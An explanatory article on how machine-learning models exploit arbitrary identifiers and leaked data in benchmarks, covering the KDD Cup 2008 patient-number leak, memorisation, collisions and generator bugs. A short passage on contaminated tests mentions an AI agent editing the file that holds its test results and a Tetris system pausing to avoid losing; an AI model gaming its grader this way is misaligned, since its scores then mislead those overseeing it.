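# How models exploit arbitrary identifiers in benchmark data

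## Identifiers, shortcuts and leakage

A benchmark is a set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to score and compare machine-learning models. Most benchmarks also contain identifiers, such as patient numbers or file names, that serve only to tell records apart. In 2008 a team from IBM Research and Tel Aviv University won the KDD Cup, a yearly data mining competition whose task that year was to find breast cancer in X-ray images. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) report in *Breast Cancer Identification* that the team noticed the patient numbers in the contest data predicted which patients had cancer, and that it gave its model an input derived from them.

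A patient's number has no effect on her health, so a model that relies on it can do well in a contest and be useless in a clinic that numbers its patients differently. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The review uses "construct validity" to mean the extent to which the score is evidence about the phenomenon. An identifier that predicts the answer reduces construct validity even when the task and the metric appear sound.

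### Kinds of identifier

An identifier is a value that names an object or a record. A library card number is an everyday example.

An identifier is arbitrary if it could be swapped for another without changing the correct answer. Cloakroom tickets are arbitrary because the attendant could hand out ticket 41 instead of ticket 12 for the same coat. The name of a chess square is an identifier but not an arbitrary one, because changing a piece's square from e4 to e5 in the record of a game changes which moves are legal.

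Arbitrary identifiers can still be informative. British number plates contain two digits that show when the car was first registered. Swapping two cars' plates would not affect their brakes, but a mechanic could guess from the original plates which car is more likely to need new brakes. Let *z* be the identifier and *y* the correct answer. The identifier is arbitrary if changing *z* alone leaves *y* unchanged. It is uninformative if P(*y* | *z*) = P(*y*) for every value of *z*, so that knowing the identifier does not change the probability of any answer. Whether an arbitrary identifier is uninformative depends on how the identifiers were assigned.

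An index-like feature is any input that records position, order or membership in a list. In a dataset, row numbers, serial numbers and file names often show the order in which records were added. Many identifiers are index-like because the easiest way to name records is to number them.

A non-unique identifier is one that several objects share. For example, the shirt number 10 identifies one player in a football team but many players in a league. A collision occurs when two different objects receive the same identifier.

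### Training and held-out data

A supervised model learns from examples paired with their correct answers, called labels. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a paper on the risks of leakage, writes such a dataset as a set of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the input and *y* is the label. In the cancer contest, *x* would be the measurements from an image and *y* whether the spot was malignant. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the labels.

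A model could predict its training examples well just by memorizing them, so developers hold back part of the data, usually a random part, as a test set. They run the finished model on the test inputs, compare its predictions with the labels and publish the score. Splitting the data at random gives both parts the same statistical make-up, so the test score estimates how well the model would do on new cases from the same source.

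### Chance rate, accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right. It means little without the chance rate, which is the score a model can reach with no information about the individual case. If a test has four answer options and each is correct equally often, the chance rate is 25%.

The chance rate can be far higher when some answers are more common than others. In the training data of the 2008 contest, 118 of the 1,712 patients had cancer. A program that called every patient healthy would be 93.1% accurate but find no cancers. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), a survey of errors across 17 scientific fields, lists using accuracy on such imbalanced data as a recurring mistake.

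For questions with two possible answers, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) instead. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives two sick patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the model ranks the sick patient higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

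An AUC of 1.0 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The program that calls everybody healthy gives all patients the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUC is exactly 0.5, whatever the share of sick patients. A model with an AUC well below 0.5 has scores that contain real information but rank patients in the wrong order. If its AUC is 0.2, reversing the ranking would give 0.8. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a model can rank patients perfectly even if the risks it predicts are ten times too high.

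### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the benchmark but not on the task the benchmark is meant to measure. The term comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, who illustrate it with a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons were in other positions, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes.

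At least three rules solve the original problem. A model can classify the pictures by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Most people would say shape is the intended rule, but nothing in the training pictures favours it.

An ordinary test set also cannot show which rule a model has learned. If two rules give the same answer on every input that a source produces, they earn the same score on any test drawn from that source, under any metric. A larger test set only measures that shared score more precisely. Separating the rules requires inputs on which they disagree, such as a star in the top left corner, and the source never produces any. Collecting more training data in the same way has the same weakness, and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

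In practice an identifier seldom predicts the answer perfectly, so a model that uses it still makes some errors, which makes the shortcut harder to notice. *A prior-free blind detection of information leakage from model predictions* (Jacobs, 2026) proves a strict version of this point for models that predict risks. Suppose a model with access to improper information matches a model without it in how well it ranks the cases and in calibration (of the cases given a 20% risk, about 20% turn out positive). No calculation on the predictions and outcomes can then tell the two models apart. An auditor would need outside knowledge of how well any model could do without the improper information.

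A patient number can be a shortcut, as location was for the stars and moons. The test patients and their numbers are new, but if the same office issued the numbers in the same way as those in the training set, a rule such as "patients with low numbers are more likely to have cancer" carries over to the test set. Memorising individual numbers would not help a model with new patients.

### Leakage and legitimate inputs

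Leakage is the fault in the data that corresponds to a model's shortcut. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target (the thing to be predicted) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The definition depends on what counts as legitimate. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) restates this criterion in terms of time, counting an input as legitimate if the model could properly have it at the moment of prediction.

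*Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009), a longer study by the team that won the 2008 contest, sets a timing rule for input data. If a prediction is made at time *t* and the outcome becomes fixed later, at *t* + Δ*t*, every input value must date from *t* or earlier and must not have been updated since. For example, the number of days an employee has missed through illness is not a valid predictor of that illness, because the illness caused the absences. The team met a subtler case when it tried to predict which companies would buy IBM products. It wanted to use the text of the companies' websites, but could get only versions from after the purchases, when a company's site often named the product it had bought.

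Medical research has many similar cases. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure using inputs that included drugs for treating it. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a review of kidney-disease models, reports that inputs correlated with the diagnostic criteria improved every model it tested and raised one model's accuracy by 5%.

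The timing rule is not enough to decide whether a model may use an identifier. A hospital issues a patient number before the diagnosis, and the number is available when a doctor wants a prediction, so it would pass the rule. Rosset and colleagues discuss this problem, and their answer depends on why the number and the disease are correlated. If patients ended up in a certain range of numbers because they had cancer, the number is a consequence of the outcome and a model may not use it. If the ranges happen to correspond to regions where cancer is more common, and the model will serve those same regions, the information is legitimate, though they add that it would be better to give the model the region directly.

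Kapoor and Narayanan's definition deals with identifiers more easily. They treat leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from data collection, sampling or processing and will be absent from the population of interest. The test is then whether the link between number and disease would hold outside the dataset. Judging this takes knowledge of the field and of how the data came about, so Kapoor and Narayanan leave it to the researcher, who should justify each input. The answer also depends on the task. *Don't Push the Button!* gives the example of a photograph's background, which can be a spurious clue in one task but is relevant to telling day from night.

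A shortcut can exist without leakage. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them and fail when the cow is on a beach. Cows do stand on grass, so this association did not come from an error in preparing the data. By contrast, the link between a patient number and cancer came from how people numbered patients and assembled records, so a model that uses it takes a shortcut that leakage made possible.

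### Contaminated tests and tampered graders

An identifier shortcut occurs only when a model predicts answers from identifiers. Two other faults also raise benchmark scores, and accounts of "cheating" models often do not distinguish among the three.

Contamination occurs when test items appear in a model's training data. The model can then recall the answers even if every identifier is random. Sharma measured the effect by copying a fifth of the test records, labels included, into the training data of eight datasets. AUC rose by an average of 1.52 percentage points. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and can single out very specific records, gained 2.55 points, while logistic regression, a simpler method, gained 0.65. With language models, people usually suspect that the training text contained the questions. Bean and colleagues cite evidence that scores drop markedly on newly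 written questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because of contamination, in their view.

New questions expose contamination because the model has no stored answers to them, but they do not expose an identifier shortcut if their identifiers are assigned the same way as those of the old questions.

Another of Sharma's experiments shows how easily leakage can be mistaken for a model exploiting identifiers. Sharma added a column of random category codes to each dataset, with about five records per code, and then replaced each code with the average label of the records that shared it. The codes themselves carried no information, but including test labels in the averages raised the AUC by 2.42 points over a version that used training labels only. In a follow-up with logistic regression, the gain was 5.87 points with about two records per code and 0.61 with fifty, because a record's own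 label makes up roughly 1/*c* of an average over *c* records. Someone who saw only the result might attribute the gain to the codes, but it came from averages that had copied test labels into the inputs.

The remaining fault is tampering with the grader. An AI agent that can run commands might edit the file that holds its test results, and its score would then no longer measure its answers. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a related problem, reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the literal scoring rule but defeats its purpose. Their example is an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it could not lose. By contrast, a model with an identifier shortcut returns ordinary predictions and the grader compares them with the true labels, so the high score is a correct count of right answers.

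## What random and repeated identifiers should do to learning

If every identifier in a benchmark is drawn at random, without regard to the answers, no rule can gain accuracy from the identifiers. A model can still lose accuracy by memorising identifiers that are useless on new cases or by confusing objects that share one. Both effects follow from simple probability, so a researcher can calculate how a model should score with random identifiers and compare that with its actual score.

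### The best score from identifiers alone

Let *I* be the identifier of a randomly chosen case and *Y* its correct answer, and let P(*i*, *y*) be the share of cases with identifier *i* and answer *y*. A model that sees only the identifier does best if it gives the most common answer for that identifier. Its accuracy is then

best accuracy = sum over *i* of (max over *y* of P(*i*, *y*)).

Suppose there are two identifiers, A and B. A appears with the answer yes in 40% of cases and with no in 10%, while B appears with yes in 20% and with no in 30%. The best rule is to answer yes for A and no for B, which is right in 40% + 30% = 70% of cases. A model that ignored the identifiers could be right in at most 60% of cases, by always answering yes.

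If *I* and *Y* are independent, P(*i*, *y*) = P(*i*) × P(*y*), and the same answer is the best guess for every identifier. The maximum of P(*y*) then comes out of the sum, and because the P(*i*) add up to 1,

best accuracy = max over *y* of P(*y*).

The chance rate, also called the base rate, is 50% for balanced yes/no questions and 20% for five equally likely options. It does not depend on the number of identifiers or how often each one repeats.

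Computer security uses the same formula, with a secret in place of the answer. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) compares an attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try before and after seeing the system's output. In the example above, these chances are 60% and 70%. *F-BLEAU* (2019) uses the corresponding error rates, which would be 40% and 30%. It calls the lower one the Bayes risk, the error of an ideal classifier that makes full use of the observation.

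Accuracy can miss a dependence when one answer is much more common than the other. If half of all patients have low numbers and a 12% risk of cancer, while the other half have high numbers and a 2% risk, "healthy" is the best guess for everyone. The best accuracy is therefore 93% with or without the numbers. But a model that ranks patients with low numbers as higher risk has an AUC of about 0.69, well above the 0.5 that independent identifiers would give.

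### Memorising identifiers

The formula applies to the true shares. In a finite dataset, some answers will be more common for some identifiers by chance, and a model can learn these coincidences.

Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses and a model learns by majority vote, giving each identifier the label it had most often in training. With one example per identifier, the model gets every training example right. With two, the labels agree half the time, and the model gets both right. The other half of the time they differ, and it gets one right, so its expected training accuracy is 75%. For any even number *n* of examples per identifier, the expected training accuracy is 1/2 + C(*n*, *n*/2)/2ⁿ⁺¹, where C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the *n* examples.

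| Examples per identifier | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 50% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.3% | 50% |

The excess over 50% is roughly 0.4 divided by the square root of *n*, the number of examples per identifier, so a hundred times as many examples reduce it to a tenth. Held-out accuracy stays at 50% because each new case's label is a new coin toss, even if its identifier appeared in training.

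Statistical learning theory describes this in terms of capacity, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines as how flexibly a class of rules can fit any possible training sample. The paper explains that a low capacity guarantees, with high probability, that training and true error are close. For rules that assign yes or no to each of *m* identifiers, the capacity is *m*, because such rules can fit any labelling of *m* cases with different identifiers. If every case has its own identifier, the capacity grows as fast as the dataset and the guarantee never applies.

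Geirhos and colleagues use the term "overfitting features" for inputs that give the right output on the training data but not on an ordinary test set. Memorised identifiers behave this way, so an ordinary test exposes them, but it does not expose shortcuts.

Some methods memorise identifiers without an explicit lookup table. The method in Sharma's experiment with random codes, for example, replaces each category with the average label of its examples, often pulled towards an overall average. In *CatBoost*, a paper on a software library from Yandex, Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017) consider the case where every category value is unique and the labels are coin tosses. Suppose the overall average is 0.5 and has the same weight as one example. Each training case labelled 1 then receives the value 0.75, and each case labelled 0 receives 0.25, so a single threshold separates them perfectly.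 Every test case receives 0.5, because its category has no training examples. The test cases therefore all fall on the same side of the threshold, and the accuracy is 50%.

Leaving each case's own label out of its average does not solve the problem. Prokhorenkova and colleagues give the example of a category that all cases share. With 50 positive and 50 negative cases, the average of the other labels is 49/99 for a positive case and 50/99 for a negative one, so a threshold between the two values again classifies the training data perfectly. To solve this, they put the training cases in a random order and compute each case's average only from the cases before it.

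### Random labels and random images

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how readily large neural networks memorise by replacing the labels in image collections with random ones. On CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a version of the Inception network fitted 100% of the random training labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, the larger Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

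In another experiment, random noise replaced the pictures. Each noise image has no connection with any class but differs from all the others, so it is in effect a unique identifier. The networks again fitted the training data perfectly. They began to converge sooner than with real pictures and random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than pictures of the same kind of object do.

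Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters (adjustable numbers) can fit any labelling of *n* examples with *d* input values each. If the only input is a patient number, *d* is 1, so a network with 3,425 parameters could fit any set of diagnoses for the 1,712 patients in the training data of the 2008 cancer contest.

A network can memorise and learn the real task at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels instead of jumping to the level of guessing. A network with a perfect training score can therefore still do well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the explanation for this incomplete because, although training favours simple models among those that fit perfectly according to recent accounts, no theorem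 connects this kind of simplicity with success on new cases.

### Why decision trees favour identifiers

A decision tree repeatedly divides the training cases into two groups according to the value of one input, choosing at each step the division that best separates the labels. An input with two categories can be divided in only one way, but one with four can be divided in seven ways and one with twenty in 524,287. The more divisions the tree tries, the more likely one is to separate the labels well by chance.

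Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested random forests on 120 simulated cases with coin-toss labels and five inputs unrelated to them: one continuous measurement and four categorical inputs with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 repetitions, a standard forest chose categorical inputs more often the more categories they had. The bias was even stronger in the Gini importance, a score for how much splitting on an input improves the separation of the labels.

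The preference can also reduce accuracy. In a second simulation, the input with two categories did predict the label, and a model that used it correctly would have had an error rate of 30%. The standard forest's error rate was 40.3%. The error rate was 33.8% for an alternative forest that chose inputs with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories and trained each tree on a subsample without repeated cases.

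A different importance score, which shuffles an input's values and records how much accuracy falls, was close to zero on average for uninformative inputs. But it varied most for those with many categories, so an uninformative input of this kind could still look important in a single run. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) later introduced a corrected Gini importance without the bias towards inputs with many categories. A high uncorrected Gini importance for a patient number is weak evidence that the number leaks the diagnosis, because random numbers would probably score high too.

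Graph neural networks can also overfit random identifiers, as Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*.

### Objects that share an identifier

Giving several objects the same identifier makes memorisation harder, but a model that relies on the identifier can no longer tell those objects apart.

Collisions are common even when there are many more identifiers than objects. If *k* objects each draw at random from *m* identifiers, the probability of at least one collision is

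1 − (1 − 1/*m*)(1 − 2/*m*) … (1 − (*k* − 1)/*m*).

If ten objects are each randomly assigned one of 100 identifiers, the probability that at least two share an identifier is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.91), or about 37%. The probability is this high because ten objects form 45 pairs, and each pair has a 1% chance of a match. With 1,000 identifiers, it falls to about 4.4%.

Suppose a question gives the identifier of one of the ten objects, chosen at random, and the model must pick out that object. If two objects have that identifier, even a perfect model has to guess between them. Ten draws from 100 identifiers produce 9.56 different ones on average, and the model can be right about only one object per identifier, so the highest possible accuracy is 95.6%.

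The best measurements of this harm come from recommender systems, which predict what users will watch or click on. These systems store a list of learned numbers for each user and item. Memorising identifiers is legitimate here, because the same users and items come back. To save memory, developers often use a hash function, a formula whose results look random, to assign identifiers to a fixed number of storage slots. Identifiers that land in the same slot share their learned numbers.

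Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Probe Zero Collision Hash (MPZCH)*, report that Meta's standard hash function had a collision rate of 29.6% with 150 million user identifiers and 200 million slots. Random assignment would give the same rate, since about 105.5 million slots would be in use, 29.6% fewer than the number of identifiers. With 500 million slots, the collision rate was still 13.6%. Zhao and colleagues then gave every user a separate slot in a video-ranking model with about 3 billion monthly users. Predictions improved in 14 of 17 tasks and stayed about the same in the other three. The gains were small, at most 0.38% among those they list, but the model had already been tuned for years.

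Sharing a slot can also help if the objects have something in common. *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of identifying advertisements in a simplified version of Meta's ranking model. The first put about three random advertisements in each slot, the second gave each advertisement its own slot, and the third grouped advertisements by the content of their text and images. The table shows the prediction error relative to always predicting the average response rate, so lower is better.

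| Identifiers | All advertisements | New advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Shared at random | 0.82663 | 0.83524 |
| Unique | 0.82645 | 0.83453 |
| Shared by content | 0.82621 | 0.83180 |

Sharing by content helped most with new advertisements. A new pizza advertisement could start with what the model had learned from earlier ones, whereas a new unique identifier started with random numbers. Unique identifiers were slightly better for the most popular advertisements, which had plenty of data. *Stop Treating Collisions Equally* (Hu and Ou, 2026) similarly distinguishes harmful collisions, which join unrelated items, from harmless ones, which join redundant items. Its method pushes apart only the harmful pairs, and it improved ranking quality by 5.9% over the best alternative on public datasets.

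### What a gain from shared identifiers means

Merging identifiers cannot add information about the answer, since a model given the originals could do the merging itself. If the original identifiers are independent of the answer and the merging ignores the answer, the merged identifiers are independent of it too, and the best accuracy from them is still the base rate. So if a model reads only shared identifiers and beats the base rate on held-out data, the distribution of those identifiers must depend on the answer. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the two were connected through the content of the advertisements, which is a legitimate input. Benchmark identifiers that are supposed to be arbitrary should have no such connection to the answer.

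The gain has to be larger than chance would explain. With 1,000 questions and a base rate of 20%, the standard error of the score is about 1.3 percentage points, so a score of 21% is little evidence of a real gain, while 25% is strong evidence.

Scores also have to be compared with the base rate, since a model with shared identifiers may outscore one with unique identifiers just because it has less to memorise. Adding random inputs to a model that already has useful ones can even raise its accuracy. In *Getting Better from Worse*, Mentch and Zhou (2020) added columns of random numbers to the data for bagging, a method that averages many decision trees. In simulations with five useful inputs and very noisy outcomes, bagging with more than about 50 random columns usually predicted better than the best random forest without them. With enough noise added to the outcomes, bagging with random columns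 also beat ordinary bagging on 12 of 14 real datasets.

Mentch and Zhou explain that the random columns compete with the real inputs for places in the trees. Weak inputs then have less influence on the average, which keeps the model from following noise in the training data. Because random columns can improve a model this way without predicting anything themselves, an improvement from adding identifiers to a full model does not prove leakage. A cleaner check is an identifier-only baseline, a model that receives no other input.

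That baseline can miss identifiers that are informative only in combination with other inputs. For example, a dataset might contain pictures of stars and moons in numbered files, where the answer is yes only for stars with even numbers and moons with odd ones. If all four combinations are equally common, the number or the picture alone gives 50% accuracy, but together they give 100%. Truly random identifiers are independent of the answer and the other inputs taken together, which rules out this case as well.

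### A constructed example with five objects

In this invented example, a sensible precaution can leak the answer. A program writes questions about five objects, one of which is the correct answer. To keep the answer unambiguous, it gives the correct object a random identifier from a set of ten and doesn't let any other object have it. It then gives each of the other four objects, the distractors, a random identifier from the remaining nine, so distractors can share one. Finally, it shuffles the five objects.

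The answer's identifier always occurs exactly once, so a model with no other information about the objects can rule out every object whose identifier repeats and choose at random among the rest. There are 9⁴ = 6,561 equally likely ways to assign identifiers to the four distractors, and they fall into five patterns of repetition.

| Distractors' identifiers | Number of ways | Identifiers that occur once, including the answer's | Chance of picking the answer |
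|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 3,024 | 5 | 1/5 |
| One pair, two others | 3,024 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Three the same, one other | 288 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Two pairs | 216 | 1 | 1 |
| All the same | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Weighting each chance by its number of ways gives 1,981.8/6,561, or about 30.2%, compared with 20% for a random guess. No rule based on the identifiers alone can do better, because every object whose identifier occurs once is equally likely to be the answer. Held-out questions from the same program would not reveal this shortcut.

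The size of the leak depends on how often the distractors collide. With 100 identifiers instead of ten, the same rule scores only about 20.8%, and that gain would reach two standard errors only with roughly 9,500 questions. With four identifiers, the rule scores 55.6%.

The gain disappears if the program assigns identifiers to all five objects from the same ten in the same way and then chooses the answer uniformly at random. Suppose *s* of the objects have an identifier that occurs once. The answer is among them with probability *s*/5, and if it is, the model picks it with probability 1/*s*, so the model is correct with probability 1/5 whatever *s* is. If no identifier occurs once, the model guesses among all five, which also gives 1/5.

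In this version, the answer can share its identifier with a distractor, so a question that refers to objects by identifier could be ambiguous. Giving all five objects different identifiers avoids both problems, because every identifier then occurs once and the rule again does no better than guessing among five objects.

### How generators leak the answer

The program in the example leaked information about the answer because it sampled identifiers differently for the answer and the distractors. No distractor could receive the answer's identifier, but two distractors could share one because the program drew theirs with replacement. The opposite fault occurs if the distractors all receive different identifiers and the answer's is then drawn from the full set. Any repeated identifier must then belong to the answer and one distractor, so a model that picks randomly between those two is right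 half the time.

Correct and incorrect objects can also get identifiers from different ranges, for example when separate parts of a program, or separate people, create them. Even overlapping ranges can leak information about the answer. Suppose the identifiers of four distractors are drawn at random from 1 to 100, and the answer's from 1 to 50. A model that picks at random among the objects numbered 50 or below is right 38.75% of the time, compared with 20% if it guesses among all five.

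Issuing identifiers in order is perhaps the easiest mistake to make. If a program creates the answer first, then the distractors, and numbers them with a counter, the answer always gets the lowest number. Shuffling the objects afterwards does not help if they keep their numbers. Identifiers that look random can have the same flaw. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) lists identifiers that AI agents see in the software tools they use. Some are plain counters, such as ticket numbers. Others, such as message timestamps and UUIDv7 codes, are based on creation time, so they reveal order even if part of the code is random. UUIDv4 codes have a random component and no timestamp.

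The remaining fault on this list is reusing a seed. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If a program restarts from the same seed before drawing the labels and again before drawing the identifiers, the same numbers determine both. For example, it might draw a number between 0 and 1 for each case, label the case yes if the number is above 0.5, and later multiply the same number by 100 to get the identifier. Every case with an identifier above 50 would then be labeled yes, yet the identifiers would pass a test of whether they are evenly spread.

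Reusing a seed for the training and test sets can also give both sets the same pairs of identifiers and labels, but with different objects. A lookup table learned in training would then work on the test set too, so memorisation that should have produced 50% held-out accuracy would produce 100%.

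## Serial numbers that record where and when data were collected

People usually number records in the order they receive them, and records often arrive in batches, such as one hospital's files followed by another's. Each batch then has its own range of numbers. If a particular answer is more common in some batches than in others, a record's number predicts its answer.

### How a range of numbers comes to stand for a group

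Suppose a research project collects the records of 1,000 women from a screening clinic, 10 of whom have cancer. Ten cases are too few to train a model, so the project adds the records of 200 patients from a cancer ward, 160 of whom have the disease. The import program numbers the clinic's records from 1 to 1,000 and the ward's from 1,001 to 1,200. Someone then shuffles the records and divides them at random into training and test sets, but every record keeps its number.

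A model that labels patients numbered above 1,000 as sick and the rest as healthy is right in 1,150 of the 1,200 cases, or 95.8%, compared with 85.8% for labeling everyone healthy. The model's AUC is about 0.95, and it does equally well on the test set.

Batches can also correspond to time periods or diagnoses. A hospital might add old cancer cases to a collection of recent routine examinations, or a clerk might enter all confirmed cancers before the benign cases. Sorting by diagnosis causes the worst leak, because whole runs of consecutive serial numbers then share a diagnosis.

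Rosset and colleagues trace part of the problem to privacy measures. To hide a patient's identity, hospitals replace a real identifier, such as a social security number, with one that a computer system generates. The new number can contain information about when and where the system recorded the patient, so it may still show which batch the patient came from.

Such traces are harmless if they are unrelated to the answer. The team that won the 2008 KDD Cup also won a contest that year on hospital infections, run by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. The team noticed that a small, steady share of patient numbers appeared in two consecutive years, but none appeared in three. Rosset and colleagues took this as evidence of how the numbers had been assigned, but it did not help predict who had an infection.

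### The patient numbers in KDD Cup 2008

Siemens Medical Solutions, which organised the KDD Cup that year, supplied data from X-ray images showing two views of each breast. Its software had marked suspicious spots, or "candidates", and described each one by its coordinates and 117 numerical features, which Siemens did not explain. The training data contained 102,294 candidates from 1,712 patients. Of these, 623 were malignant, all from the 118 patients with cancer.

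When Perlich and colleagues plotted the candidates against the patient numbers, they found three ranges with wide gaps between them. The highest range had a cancer rate of 1.7%, but all 18 of its cancer patients and only three of its healthy patients had numbers below 4,870,000. The team therefore split that range in two.

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
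| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

Ranking the training patients by the cancer rate of their group, without using the images, gives an AUC of about 0.95. The team drew the last boundary after seeing the diagnoses, which could have made it seem more predictive than it was, but Perlich and colleagues report that the pattern also held in the test data.

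They guessed that the ranges stood for different institutions. One might have been a preventive clinic where few patients had cancer, and another a treatment centre where many did. The organisers later said they had combined examples from different time periods to increase the number of positive cases. In a later interview, Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*, Perlich still described the groups as four locations. The organisers were better placed to know how they had built the dataset, but in both accounts the ranges predicted cancer because they separated groups with different cancer rates.

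The team added the group to its model as an input with four possible values. The team also built a separate model for each group, but this did not improve the results, presumably because some groups had too few training examples.

### Why the leak decided only one of the two tasks

In the first task, entrants ranked the candidates by how likely they were to be malignant. A model counted as finding a cancer patient if it flagged at least one of her malignant candidates. The organisers plotted the share of cancer patients found against the number of false alarms per image, and scored each model by the area under this curve between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms. They chose this range because they thought radiologists would accept checking about one false alarm per patient. Since the range is 0.1 wide, the highest possible score is 0.1, and a score of 0.08 means the model found 80% of the cancer patients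 on average across the range.

The team tested its models on half of the training patients, including 59 with cancer. A linear model scored 0.0834 without the patient group and 0.0882 with it, a gain equivalent to finding about three more of the 59 patients. Averaging several models raised the score to 0.0900, and reordering the candidates so that the top places went to more patients raised it to 0.0930.

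The final entry scored 0.0933 on the contest's test set, and the runner-up scored 0.089. The gain from the patient group was therefore about as large as the winning margin, although the two were measured on different patients. In the interview, Perlich remembered that adding the patient number improved performance by "easily thirty percent", but the gain in the 2008 figures is about 6%.

The gain was modest because all of a patient's candidates share her number. The average patient had about 60 candidates, and the average cancer patient had about five malignant ones. Even if the number showed for certain that a patient had cancer, a model would still need the image features to pick out her malignant candidates.

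The second task was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. The result therefore depended entirely on the cancer patient the model ranked safest. Suppose a model ranks all 1,712 patients perfectly, except that it ranks one cancer patient as safer than all but 199 of the 1,594 healthy ones. Its AUC is still about 0.99, but the longest valid list shrinks from 1,594 patients to 199.

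The team's models had this weakness when they did not use the patient group as an input. When they ranked the training patients from least to most likely to have cancer, the first cancer patient typically appeared within about the first 200. These misranked patients had numbers between 4,000,000 and 4,870,000, the small group in which nearly everyone had cancer. With the patient group as an input, the models ranked the 1,023 patients numbered above 4,870,000 first, and the first cancer patient appeared at around position 1,100.

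In the test data, 970 patients had numbers above 4,870,000. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients and won by a wide margin. Perlich and colleagues call the leak "clearly essential" to this entry and say it explains the gap between the entry and the next best result. Anyone could have listed the 970 patients, almost as many as the team submitted, without using the X-rays.

### Recovering the groups from the images

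Perlich and colleagues suspected that deleting the patient numbers would not have solved the problem. If the groups came from different machines, for example, their images might differ in average brightness, which a model could learn to use to recognise the group.

To test this, they tried to predict a candidate's group from its 117 features. They used only non-malignant candidates, because cancer was more common in some groups and would have helped identify them. Logistic regression identified the group with numbers below 20,000 with an AUC of 0.865, and the group with numbers above 4,870,000 with an AUC of 0.75. These figures are for single candidates, so a model that combined all of a patient's candidates could probably identify her group more reliably.

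Perlich and colleagues concluded that any reasonable model could partly infer a patient's group, and therefore her chance of having cancer, from the features. Entrants who never looked at the patient numbers therefore probably benefited from the leak too. The team expected every model built on the data to do worse on a different population, but did not measure how much worse.

Their test also does not show what differed between the images. In the interview, Perlich attributed the differences to the machines' calibration, which gave each location its own grey levels. The patients might also have differed between groups, for example in age or breast density, and some of those differences could be legitimate information about risk.

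### Serial numbers in two public mammography collections

*Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, November 2026) reported a much stronger leak in the Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD), which contains 5,202 images of 1,872 breasts with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. All three authors work for Qanary, which develops mammography software, and two have applied for a patent on checking input data.

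CMMD's patient identifiers have the form D1-0001, where the prefix D1 or D2 shows which of two sub-collections the patient belongs to. Of the 1,107 breasts in D1, 50.9% have a malignant diagnosis, compared with 98.4% of the 765 in D2. The prefix alone predicts malignancy with an AUC of 0.7753. The dataset's creators had described the two parts, but a study that pools them without accounting for the prefix still has this leak.

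Accuracy would not reveal this leak, because malignant breasts are the majority in both parts and the best guess is "malignant" whatever the prefix.

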